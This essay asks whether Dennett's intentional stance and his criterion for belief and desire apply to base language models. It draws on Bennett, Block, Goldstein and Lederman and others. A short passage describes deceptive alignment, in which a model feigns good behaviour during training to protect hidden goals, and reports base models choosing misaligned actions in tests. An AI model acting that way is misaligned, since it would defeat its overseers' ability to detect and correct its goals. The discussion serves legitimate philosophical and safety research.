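# The Intentional Stance Applied to Base Language Models

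## What a base language model is, and three ways to predict a system

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett named it and spent much of his career working out what follows when it succeeds. A base language model is a computer program trained only to predict existing text. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude from base models. Does the intentional stance work on a base model, and if so, whose beliefs and desires does it identify? These questions belong to both the philosophy of mind and AI research, where some arguments about the dangers of advanced AI depend on the answers.

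### Predicting one token at a time

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary holds between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Given some text, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

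Those numbers come from training, which starts with a model that predicts badly. Developers run it over an enormous quantity of real text, most of it from the web, and at each position a program checks what probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the true next word was "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it was "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. Complete confidence in the right token costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability of the right token approaches zero. Over a stretch of text with T predictions, training lowers the average:

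L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

Training makes many small adjustments to the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The model's outputs during training don't change the text it reads next, so even after a poor guess, it makes its next prediction from the real text.

A model trained to predict text learns facts about the world as well as spelling and grammar, because facts help with the prediction. For example, a model that gives a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin", after a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* has learned a fact about the book.

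To get text out of a trained model, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In the toy example, "all" would come up in about 44 draws out of 100 and "that" in about 8. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities. Lowering it to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A program can also take the likeliest token every time, but Jurafsky and Martin point out that the result is generic and often repetitive, so people mostly sample.

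Because a base model's completions are sampled, the same opening, or prompt, can lead to many different ones. Even someone who knew the model perfectly could not predict which completion would appear on a given run without also knowing the results of the random draws. An observer can hope to predict how often each kind of completion appears.

### What post-training changes

A base model continues an instruction as it would any other text. *Post-training* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. When prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, the model replied with another request: "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable continuation, since a line like the prompt could easily come from a list of similar exercises. A post-trained model answers the request instead. In the version of the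 example that Bunescu shows students in *Post-Training for Alignment with User Intent*, the answer begins "Some people went".

Ministral 3 3B, a small recent model, shows the same difference. Barolo ran its base and instruction-tuned versions on a single prompt. The base version continued the text, and the tuned version answered the question.

Post-training usually has two parts. First, developers continue training the model on instructions paired with good responses, using the same loss as before. Then people or other models judge which of several responses is better, and further training makes the preferred kind more probable. Both parts adjust the probabilities of the existing model.

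A base model can imitate an assistant fairly well without post-training if the prompt makes an assistant's answer the likely continuation. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a prompt made of fourteen earlier conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully. If a user adds a new question at the end, the likely continuation is a helpful reply.

It is hard to describe how a base language model behaves without talking as if it had a mind. Jurafsky and Martin write that the model in the moon-landing example "ignores the intent of the request" and relies on its "natural inclination", yet on the same page they write that language models "don't have intentionality". The first way of talking may be just a convenience, but that leaves open why it is convenient and whether it could ever be more than that. Dennett faced a version of this problem in 1971 with chess-playing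 computers.

### Three stances toward a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how an opponent might predict a chess-playing computer's moves. He distinguished three strategies, which he called stances.

The physical stance predicts what an object will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. To predict a chess computer's move this way, one would trace the energy of the opponent's keystrokes through the circuits until the computer printed its reply. Dennett thought this would work in principle but called it "a pointless and herculean labor". The physical stance works well for predicting breakdowns, such as a computer printing nothing because it isn't plugged in, which no one could predict from the program alone.

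Someone who takes the design stance assumes that each part of a machine will do its job, and ignores what the machine is made of. A patient opponent with a copy of the program could work out the computer's move by following the instructions by hand. The parts can be as small as transistors or as large as a routine that generates strategies, depending on how much detail the prediction needs. The stance also applies to things that aren't artefacts, as when a gardener expects heavy pruning to bring denser foliage. Nobody wrote a base model's weights by hand, so its "design" has to include what training shaped the model to do.

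By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complicated for even their own designers to predict from the program. An opponent could still predict a move by working out which one was best. Someone who does this takes the intentional stance, which means crediting the computer with goals (checkmate, winning pieces), constraints (the rules) and information about the position, then expecting it to do whatever is most rational given all three. Dennett thought it a small step from there to calling the information its beliefs and the goals its desires. The prediction depends on what is ascribed to the computer. For example, if it has the information that its opponent can't see four moves ahead, a trap five moves deep becomes the sensible thing to play. Dennett admitted that such predictions are precarious. They fail when the program plays badly, when several moves are equally good, or when the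 person predicting is a weaker player than the machine. But they came true often enough to be useful, and no other way of predicting the programs was manageable at the time.

All three stances can apply to the same computer. Dennett says the person repairing it takes the physical stance, the person redesigning it takes the design stance, and the person trying to beat it takes the intentional stance. He sees no inconsistency in moving between them. In 1971 he claimed only that one can predict the computer by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and that the calculation is the same whether one calls them beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". He later proposed a much bolder criterion, on which a system that is predictable enough in this way really does have beliefs and desires.

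The rules of chess define winning, so a player knows which goal to ascribe to an opponent before the first move. No comparable rules define a goal for text, so anyone who takes the intentional stance toward a language model has to work out which goal to ascribe to it, and there is more than one candidate.

### Linda, David and the reference

A short story published by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, shows the difficulty. They supplied the opening, and the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it. Linda hopes that David, a former colleague, will recommend her for a vice president's job at a company called Nexus Corp. She doesn't know that David has been pursuing the same job for months and sees it as the chance of his career. When she asks, he has to choose between helping a friend and protecting his own ambitions. He chooses his ambitions and gives her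 a lukewarm reference, which leaves her with little chance of getting the job.

What would have let an observer see that ending coming?

An observer who knows that the model produces plausible continuations can predict that the ending will be in fluent English, will be about Linda and David, and will probably resolve the dilemma. But that isn't enough to predict what David will choose. Even if the model wanted to predict text well, knowing that wouldn't be enough either.

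Treating David as the agent works better. He wants the job, and he knows something that Linda does not. A glowing reference would help a rival, and a flat refusal might make her wonder why. A lukewarm reference hurts her chances and keeps his secret. We would reason the same way about a chess opponent, and the reasoning fits the ending closely even though David is fictional. It isn't conclusive, because David presumably also wants to help his friend. An observer who gave that wish more weight would have wrongly expected a confession or a generous letter.

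The observer might also have thought about the story's likely author. An author who sets up a secret rivalry usually means to use it, and a story that reads like an exercise in business ethics usually includes someone who behaves badly. Or the observer might have ignored desires altogether, tallied the endings in a large enough collection of stories about office rivals, and predicted the most common one.

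Marks and colleagues hold that producing this text "requires" the model to represent what both characters and the story's implied author believe, intend and want. This fits their broader view that language models simulate characters. "Requires" seems strong for a passage this short with an ending this familiar, since a good enough tally might have produced the same words. David might also have stepped aside on another run, and we can't tell how often from one published sample. A fair comparison of these ways of predicting the model would need many runs and many stories, preferably some with less familiar endings.

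### Why it matters whether a base model has goals

Part of the interest comes from a worry called deceptive alignment, which is that a model might behave well in training only because good behaviour protects some other goal it already has. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, lists four conditions for this. The model must have goals about the outside world, long-term goals must influence what it does, it must understand what its trainers are aiming for, and it must know that it is a model in training. The order in which these arrive makes a large difference. If a model understands people before it has any goals of its own, post-training can attach its first real goals to things it already understands, and it has no earlier goal to protect. If the goals come first, it may have a reason to hide them. Wheaton expects understanding to come first, because pretraining supplies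 a great deal of understanding but no goals beyond the trivial one of predicting the next token. A sceptic can answer that a model might become goal-directed about prediction itself early in pretraining. Deciding between these views requires a test for goals that works on a model with no post-training, and observing the model's choices is not enough. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers gave base models questions in which one of the available actions was misaligned, and the models selected it 45% of the time. Adding more text about misaligned AI to the pretraining data raised the figure to 51%, and adding more text about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%. But the percentages would be the same whether the models had acquired different goals or different expectations about what an AI in a text does next.

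## Dennett's criterion for having beliefs and desires

An experiment can show whether a base model has goals only once we have decided what counts as having a goal. Dennett discussed a chess computer in 1971 without settling what it would take for the computer to have goals. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) proposed a criterion for people, animals and machines. He wrote that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well enough is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

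For single beliefs, Dennett held that a system believes that p if the intentional stance works on it and "p occurs as a belief in the best (most predictive) interpretation". He wrote this about belief, but an interpretation has to ascribe beliefs and desires together, so the natural extension is that a system's goals are the ones in its most predictive interpretation.

Dennett held that there is an objective fact about what someone believes, but that an observer can see it only by taking the intentional stance and can confirm it only by checking how well the predictions turn out. Philosophers call views like this interpretationism, a name he accepted with some reluctance. He thought it kept what was right in two opposing views. Many people think a person either has a belief or doesn't, as with a virus, and that an outsider can only guess from the symptoms. Others think that whether someone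 has a belief depends on who is asking, as it does with whether someone has style.

### Working out what a system ought to want

In chess, the rules supply the goal. In other cases, an observer who treats a system as a rational agent must first work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and then which desires it ought to have on the same grounds. The observer can then predict what it would be rational for the system to do.

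Dennett's 1971 paper gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at the mousehole on its left and some cheese at the one on its right. The mouse has working eyes, so it ought to believe that the cat is on the left and the cheese on the right. Mice need to eat and to avoid being eaten, so it ought to want to get the cheese and stay away from the cat. An observer can therefore predict that it will go right without knowing anything about its brain or past training. But the observer has to assume that the mouse can reason a little. If it could believe that there was a cat on the left and that it had better avoid cats, yet fail to conclude that it had better avoid the left, the observer couldn't use its beliefs and desires to predict where it would go.

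Dennett's criterion depends mainly on the meaning of "ought". For beliefs, his rule is to ascribe all the truths that the system's experience has made available and that matter to its interests. People in a crowded room could work out how many of the others wear glasses, but they usually have no reason to, so they form no belief about it. The rule ascribes slightly too many beliefs, because people forget things. It also leaves out false beliefs, each of which needs its own explanation, made up mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool is still right that he is in a bar and that the stool is close by.

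Under the rule for desires, the observer starts with a short list of basic ones, including survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. The observer then adds desires for whatever the system believes is good for it or a good way to get something else it wants. A bizarre or self-destructive desire needs a special explanation, just as a false belief does. The observer also starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, and revises that assumption downward when predictions fail. If predictions keep failing, the intentional stance becomes too cumbersome to use, and the observer returns to the design stance.

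Beliefs and desires are hard to pin down without knowing what a system needs. Standing under a tree shows that a man believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and it might show that he wants to stay dry, but only if he thinks the tree will shelter him. With enough ingenuity, one can fit almost any behaviour to some combination of beliefs and desires. Dennett avoided this circularity by starting from what a creature needs. He imagined landing on a planet whose inhabitants are nothing like us. If natural selection produced them, an observer can work out what threatens and sustains them, and so which goals would suit them, before predicting what they will do.

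Nobody can do this for a base model, because it doesn't need food and a bad completion doesn't threaten its survival. Training shaped it much as selection shaped the mouse, so there is some reason to expect good design. But knowing that something is well designed for a purpose doesn't settle what it wants. Selection favours mice that leave descendants, but we predict a mouse's path by assuming it wants cheese.

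People also reveal their desires by stating them. Dennett points out that no one could ascribe a wish for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy to a person who hadn't asked for them. A base model will write such an order whenever one fits a restaurant scene, so the order isn't good evidence that the model wants an omelette. The order is also the behaviour that the observer is trying to predict.

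Decision theory has a way of recovering beliefs and desires from choices, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Wilder, in *Do LLMs Have Beliefs*, points to a theorem by Savage about agents whose preferences are coherent enough. Such an agent acts as if it were choosing the act a that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

Here p(s) is the probability of the state of the world s, and u(a, s) is the value of what the act a would bring about in that state. Wilder suggests calling the probabilities the agent's beliefs, and the values can stand for its desires. But the theorem takes the agent's preferences as given, and a base model's preferences are in doubt.

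### How well the stance has to work

Dennett requires that a system be "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. The predictions must come true often, and there must be many of them. He sets no threshold for either. To illustrate volume, he imagines an American Secretary of State announcing that he has been a paid agent of the KGB. Although nothing like this has ever happened, anyone can predict dozens of consequences. The President will meet the Cabinet, the Secretary will lose his duties while investigators look into it, reporters will write about the news conference, and readers will send letters about the editorials.

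These predictions leave out most of the detail. We can't use the intentional stance to predict which trades a stockbroker will make or "the exact sequence of words a politician will utter" in a speech, but we may well be able to predict that the politician will side with the unions. A typical chess position has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones, so an observer who can't predict the exact move can still rule out most of the possibilities. This matters for base models because their whole output is exact words. It would count against the stance if it led us to expect a glowing reference from David for Linda, but not if we just failed to predict the words he wrote.

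The stance also has to supply predictions that the observer didn't already have. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is fails this condition, because we already knew it would stay there and chose the desire to fit. Dennett says the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and chess computers will do. Whether simple devices such as thermostats qualify depends largely on how strictly we read the condition, since engineers can predict them without mentioning beliefs.

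A further limit concerns how much content to ascribe to a belief. A duckling follows the first moving thing it sees after hatching, so people say it "believes" the thing is its mother. Dennett notes that we keep "believes" in quotation marks. We can predict the duckling's behaviour by ascribing to it only the idea of a thing to follow, whether or not it knows what a mother is. Dennett allows richer content as a system gains more connections with the world, until it would be hard to find a different environment in which the same internal organisation would work. A base model has very many connections to text and, while it is running, no others. An observer should therefore be slow to ascribe a desire about the world when a desire about the text would predict the same completions.

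### What the Martians miss

If beliefs depend on which predictions are practical, they seem to depend on who is predicting. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians so intelligent that we would seem as simple to them as thermostats do to engineers. They could predict everything people do by tracking subatomic particles, without needing to mention beliefs. From their point of view, we would then seem to have no beliefs.

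Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways, and so could countless other people, with the same effect on the market. The Martians could not describe what all those cases have in common.

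Dennett then set one of these Martians against a human in a prediction contest. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, asks her husband whether he is really bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and some wine. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating a vast number of physical events, including the braking at a distant junction that saves the car from a collision. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian. Dennett concedes that the story has a flaw, since a Martian who bets against a human is already treating that human as someone with beliefs and a wish to win. He thinks this helps his case because it shows that intelligent beings can't avoid taking the intentional stance toward themselves and each other.

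On this view, an observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it would work is a matter of fact. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used simple pictures to work out what it takes for a pattern to be there when nobody has noticed it. Each picture had ten rows of ninety dots, and his program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars. It then added different amounts of random noise to the pictures.

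Sending all 900 dots of such a picture takes 900 bits. If the bars are fairly clean, it takes fewer bits to send the rule for drawing them and a list of the exceptions. With one dot in a hundred wrong, an efficient code needs only about 73 bits for the exceptions. With one in four wrong, it needs about 730, which still leaves a saving if the rule is short. With half of them wrong, the exceptions take all 900 bits and the rule saves nothing. Dennett says a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". With that last clause, he answers the charge that beliefs are in the eye of the beholder.

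Dennett's example with an agent in it uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one fixed rule about their neighbours. One could in principle build a chess computer out of these cells, though it would take trillions of them. The physical stance works perfectly here, because nothing is hidden or random and anyone patient enough can calculate the next state exactly. Even so, an observer who recognises the chess player can work out in a few moments what it will probably do, and avoid hundreds of thousands of rounds of calculation. Anyone with a copy of a base model can likewise inspect its weights and arithmetic. If Dennett is right, that is no reason to deny that the model has beliefs and desires.

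Dennett calls the resulting position "mild realism", on which beliefs are real in something like the way centres of gravity are. No one will find a centre of gravity by cutting an object open, but physicists use them to make correct predictions. Richard Rorty, another American philosopher, held that the patterns exist only for those who look for them. Dennett replies that astrologers also see patterns everywhere, but no one has got rich by betting on them.

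Dennett's realism is mild because he thinks two good interpretations can disagree. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who each have a workable account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. They usually make the same predictions. When they differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones, with no pattern that either could use to improve, so each treats his own errors as noise. Donald Davidson, whose view is close to Dennett's, compared such alternatives to measuring the same temperature in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett thinks this understates the disagreement, because Brown and Jones may predict different actions. In his view, there could be two real patterns in the same behaviour and no further fact about which one gives Ella's true beliefs. He thought this was unlikely to matter in practice for human beings, but it could easily matter for a base model, where an observer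 might predict a story from its characters' motives or from its author's.

### Theories that require something inside

The philosopher Jerry Fodor required much more than a pattern in behaviour. As Dennett describes Fodor's view, beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that correspond to them, written in an inner language of thought. On this view, the pattern is exact inside the brain, and various errors distort it before it appears in behaviour, as the noise distorted the bars.

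Dennett's criterion doesn't require that a matching pattern in people's brains produce the pattern in their behaviour. He says that one can doubt the match without doubting that the behaviour has the pattern. In 1981 he expected some loose version of the language of thought to prove correct, but he didn't think that having beliefs depended on it. Once the intentional strategy works on something, we look inside and try to interpret some of its states as representations. They are representations because of their part in regulating the behaviour.

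An orderly pattern like this can appear without an orderly cause of the same shape. Birds' wings, for example, conform to the principles of aerodynamics, though no bird contains a statement of them. Dennett illustrated this with another set of pictures. He scattered black dots thickly around five centres and more thinly between them, so that there were no edges. A program then repeatedly picked a vertical strip three dots high and gave all three the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although no step specified where an edge should go.

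Dennett also thinks that beliefs can have causes and effects on his view. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws people into a restaurant by giving them a belief, and it works better in New York than in Tokyo because more people there read English. The sign's meaning to passers-by predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of its lettering does. He thinks a reliable difference of this kind is enough for something to have causal power.

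Some work on language models is closer to Fodor's view. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like: it should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a method that also covers desires and intentions. Researchers would list the functions that common sense gives each kind of state, then check which list an internal state satisfies. The paper argues that they can't yet do this successfully, even in standard cases.

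*AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers an intermediate view, that beliefs and desires are dispositions, and applies it to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with a written memory. The paper's best candidate for a desire in such an agent is a sentence in the memory that begins "You desire that". A base model on its own has no such memory, so any desires it has must be either in its weights and internal activity or, as Dennett would have it, in the pattern of its completions.

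Looking inside a model appeals to anyone worried about deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model may behave exactly like a well-meaning one in every test so far. Interpretationists can reply that the behaviour that counts includes what the system would do in situations it hasn't yet met. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, treat an interpretation as a balance between simplicity and accuracy about such unrealised cases. So the two models have different goals by Dennett's standard, but nobody can observe the difference until such a situation arises, and by then it may be too late to be useful.

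### Goldstein and Lederman's version

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have updated the criterion for language models. Goldstein summarised their 2025 view, which they call "objective interpretationism", in a comment on the pauldfr newsletter. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires exactly when the best theory of its behaviour includes them, and that theory need not mention structured representations inside the system. Goldstein compares this to geology, where the best theory includes tectonic plates because they help to explain the data, and he holds that this is enough for plates to exist. In psychology the data are behaviour. He objects to calling such states "as if" beliefs, since no one calls plates "as if" objects.

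The newsletter's author replied that geologists infer that plates exist and cause other things, which seems to be more than having a role in a good theory. This is a fair point, since a plate is a slab of rock with a position and a thickness, while a belief, on Goldstein and Lederman's view, needn't be any particular part of the system. Dennett's centres of gravity are a closer match for beliefs than plates are.

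Goldstein and Lederman also ask for the best explanation, whereas Dennett asked for the best prediction. Someone with a large enough tally of stories about office rivals might predict David's lukewarm reference as well as someone who thinks about his motives, but the tally wouldn't explain much. An ascription of goals therefore meets a standard based on explanation more easily than one based on prediction, which could decide a close case.

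### An argument for goals in base models

Applied to base models, Dennett's criterion gives the following argument.

1. A system has the goals that its most predictive intentional description ascribes to it, as long as that description predicts reliably and voluminously.
2. Some ascription of goals predicts a base model's completions reliably and voluminously.
3. No rival description predicts them as well at a feasible cost.
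4. The goals so ascribed are the model's own.

If all four are true, base models have goals.

Dennett's criterion would be false if Fodor were right that a goal has to be an inner state with a matching structure. It would also be false if we could use the intentional stance to predict a system's behavior in great detail even though the system plainly wanted nothing.

The claim that ascribing goals predicts the completions well is empirical, and it would be false if such predictions did no better than guesswork across a wide range of prompts. A base model will continue a weather table or a list of telephone numbers as readily as a story, and those texts often involve nobody whose wishes would help an observer predict the completion. Stories about people like David may be too small a part of the total for the predictions to count as voluminous. The claim would also fail if observers could find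 a fitting goal only after reading the completion, as with the lectern. This is a real danger because a base model has no needs that would suggest its goals in advance. An observer has to take the goal from the prompt, or from the way the model was trained, and commit to it before reading the completion.

The argument for attributing goals to a base model depends on the claim that no other description predicts its output as well with as little effort. One possible rival is the tally of similar stories. Another is the design-stance description of a base model as something trained to continue text the way its training data would. The model itself is a much more accurate predictor. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can calculate the probability of every next token, and for a small model this takes very little computation. If running a copy counts as a rival description, the argument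 fails. Dennett's reply to the Martians suggests that it shouldn't count, because a copy reproduces each completion without identifying what different completions have in common. Yet he recommended the intentional stance for chess computers partly because nothing else was practical, and running a base model is practical. Dennett doesn't settle which consideration matters more, so a defender of goals in base models has to argue that describing the model in terms of goals captures something that running it leaves out.

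Finally, the goals might belong to someone other than the model. David's wish for the job at Nexus Corp predicts the lukewarm reference fairly well, but it would be strange to conclude that the model wants a job at Nexus Corp. Dennett did not need to address this in his own examples, because the mouse that wants the cheese is also the one that moves toward it. In a story written by a base model, the model produces the words, but the motive belongs to a character. Goldstein suggests ascribing beliefs and desires to each conversation separately, so that the goals would be real but would not belong to the model as a whole.

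## The objection that the criterion lets too much in

Dennett applied the intentional stance freely. He said it works on clams, since a clam that believes there is danger nearby will keep its shell shut until it is convinced the danger has passed. He also applied it to apple trees, saying that where spring storms come late, gardeners should plant varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has arrived. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, so the owner of a water pump can protect it by making a better path more obvious.

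Many philosophers have thought this criterion far too generous. If clams and lightning can meet a criterion for having goals, a base model probably could too, and we would learn very little from that. Dennett refused to separate the systems that really have beliefs from those we only treat as if they did, a task he called "a Sisyphean labor". So he needed another way to stop the criterion from applying to everything.

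### Lecterns and lightning

Dennett himself raised the most extreme case: someone could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett admitted that if the lectern counts as a believer, anything does. But the lectern doesn't meet his condition that the intentional stance must yield predictions we couldn't already make.

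Requiring an ascription to add to what we already knew excludes the lectern, but not lightning. Dennett learned from the electrician where lightning would go if a second path were available, and he could act on that. But a description in terms of voltage and resistance is about as short as the intentional one, makes the same prediction, and makes many others more accurately. To exclude lightning, we also have to compare the ascription with a rival description.

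It is easy to repeat the mistake about the lectern with a base model, because anyone can read a completion and then say the model wanted to write it. In the same way, one can prove that any model maximises something.

### Thermostats and differences of degree

Thermostats are harder to exclude, because people who don't know how a thermostat works do predict its behavior by thinking about what it wants. Dennett accepts that it has beliefs but argues that they amount to very little. It might have half a dozen, but it has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so they can't be beliefs that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. All we can say is that it can believe the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F, it should do K. The same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment.

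Dennett then imagined engineers improving the thermostat. They give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It chooses its own fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs it could do without being rebuilt, so its beliefs are more clearly about heat. Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which it starts to represent the world. He thinks thermostats differ from people only in degree, but by so much that understanding a thermostat helps us very little in understanding a person.

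We can ask the same question about text predictors. A predictor works on numbers that stand for tokens, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. A predictor with only two symbols, each of which tends to follow itself, could be predicting wet and dry days or a football team's wins and losses. To reinterpret a large base model this way, someone would have to find another subject whose sequences matched those of an enormous body of human writing, which seems hopeless. By Dennett's measure, then, a large base model is very far from a thermostat. But this measures how specific its states are, and a state can be specific without being a desire, just as a street map can fit only Prague without having any desires.

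### Bennett's condition

Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who counted himself in Dennett's camp, thought Dennett could make his criterion stricter. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett considers a thermostat described as doing what it can to keep a room close to 68 degrees. We could instead say that its switch closes whenever the temperature falls to 66 and opens whenever it rises to 70, which covers exactly the same behaviour without mentioning a goal. Bennett holds that when a single mechanical account matches an intentional account in this way, the intentional account is false, however useful or interesting.

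His requirement, which he calls the unity condition, has two parts. First, a single intentional account must cover some class of a system's inputs and outputs, on which the system acted each time because it thought that doing so was the way to achieve a certain kind of goal. Second, no single mechanical generalisation may cover that class. By a mechanical generalisation he means one in which all the inputs are of one sensory kind and all the outputs are of one kind of movement, allowing for a few adjustable settings.

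An animal looking for food easily meets the condition. It runs, digs, climbs, swims or keeps still in response to many different sights, smells and sounds, which have nothing in common except that each is evidence that the animal could do something to get food. An observer who sees this can predict that "it will go after that rabbit somehow". A chameleon catching a fly might not meet the condition. If researchers discovered that one simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement, Bennett thinks sensible people would respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!"

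The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that, on this view, a creature with only one way of catching flies can't be trying to catch them. Bennett replied that it depends on what triggers the movement. If one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, few of us feel sure that the creature has a goal. If many different clues produce the movement, the creature still meets the condition. Bennett treats the condition as a matter of degree and accepts that some cases are "so-so".

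Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, considers several answers to why we should explain an animal's behavior by its wants when chemistry goes deeper. One is that we often don't know the chemistry, so talk of wants is a stopgap. Another is that we may look at things however we like, and this is the answer that lets us attribute wants to thermostats. Bennett prefers a third answer, that an explanation by wants groups together actions that a chemical explanation would leave scattered. He says Dennett often seems to rely on this without making it part of his doctrine. For example, Dennett wrote that confirming a much too simple mechanical explanation "really does disconfirm" the intentional one.

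Bennett's condition also helps us choose between goals. A monkey that gives a leopard call might want the others to climb trees, or it might want them to believe that a leopard is nearby. Usually both goals fit its behavior. We have grounds for attributing the second, more sophisticated goal only if the monkey also calls when climbing isn't the right response, for example when the others are already in the trees and could use the information in some other way. Similarly, to choose between candidate goals for a base model, we would need prompts on which those goals lead to different completions.

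A base model doesn't fail the criterion just because the same program calculates every completion. Chemistry covers everything an animal does, and Bennett doesn't count that against the animal. He asks whether the food-seeking episodes share some mechanical feature that the rest of the animal's behaviour lacks. A base model's arithmetic is the same for David's lukewarm reference, a weather table and a recipe, so it doesn't distinguish any class of completions from the rest. A simple cue in the wording of the prompts would disqualify the model if it accounted for the whole class.

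### A machine with every conversation in a table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no pattern of behaviour, however rich, is enough for a mind. He was arguing against the view that a system is intelligent if it is disposed to give sensible replies to whatever anyone might say to it. By "intelligent" he meant roughly that it has thought or reason.

Block's counterexample depends on there being only finitely many grammatical sentences of any given length. In it, programmers write down every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, and store them in a machine. A judge types a sentence. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. When the judge answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on for the hour. Philosophers call the machine Blockhead,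 though Block didn't give it that name, according to Wikipedia's *Blockhead (thought experiment)*. It can talk sensibly about anything, but all it does is search a list. Block concludes that it has no intelligence of its own and that we are admiring the programmers' work.

Block claims only that some kinds of processing, including looking up answers, don't amount to thinking. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that Martians were intelligent on the grounds that their minds processed information differently from ours.

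The example is awkward for Dennett because his criterion seems to attribute goals to a machine that is only a list. In an argument about chess openings, the machine would defend its favourite, concede small points and return to its strongest ones. An observer could predict much of this by supposing that it wanted to win.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but locates the defect in its linguistic behaviour. If that is right, Dennett can agree with Block about the machine without looking inside it. Another reply is that nobody will ever meet such a machine, because its list would be too large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible sequences of only a hundred tokens. Even if just one in 10³⁰⁰ of them were sensible, the list would need 10¹⁷⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

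Block can say that a merely possible machine is enough to refute a definition, and I think he is right if Dennett's criterion is one. But Dennett also noticed that when engineers give a machine ten per cent more to deal with, its complexity often grows by orders of magnitude. A brain is finite, compact and fast, so it must have some economical way of representing things that it can extend to new cases. For the systems we actually meet, a purely behavioural test therefore "puts a severe constraint on the internal constitution" of whatever passes it.

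A base model with ten billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about twenty gigabytes, which is too small to contain anything like Block's list. It may still have memorised many particular passages. Some sceptics say that memorisation and shortcuts fully explain what language models write, but Goldstein and Levinstein reject this. A model's size shows that lookup can't fully explain how it responds to new prompts, but an observer still has to check whether lookup explains a given completion.

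### Bodies controlled from Mars

Peacocke imagined a version of Block's table that controls a human body. The body is on Earth, and a computer on Mars directs its movements by radio. The computer stores a vast list of what a typical person with a given history would do in response to each stimulation. The body laughs, argues and goes to work, and its neighbours predict its behaviour as they predict each other's. Most people feel that it has no beliefs or desires, yet it seems to meet Dennett's criterion fully.

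Dennett admitted to feeling the force of a similar objection. He wrote that if we discovered that some "people" were organic puppets controlled by Martians, it would upset our views about believers and moral agents. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay reprinted in his collected papers, the philosopher Stephen Stich (2011) asks why it should. The puppets would be just as predictable as before, so by Dennett's definition they would still believe and want what we always thought they did. Stich takes our reaction as a sign that the ordinary concept of belief is about more than prediction.

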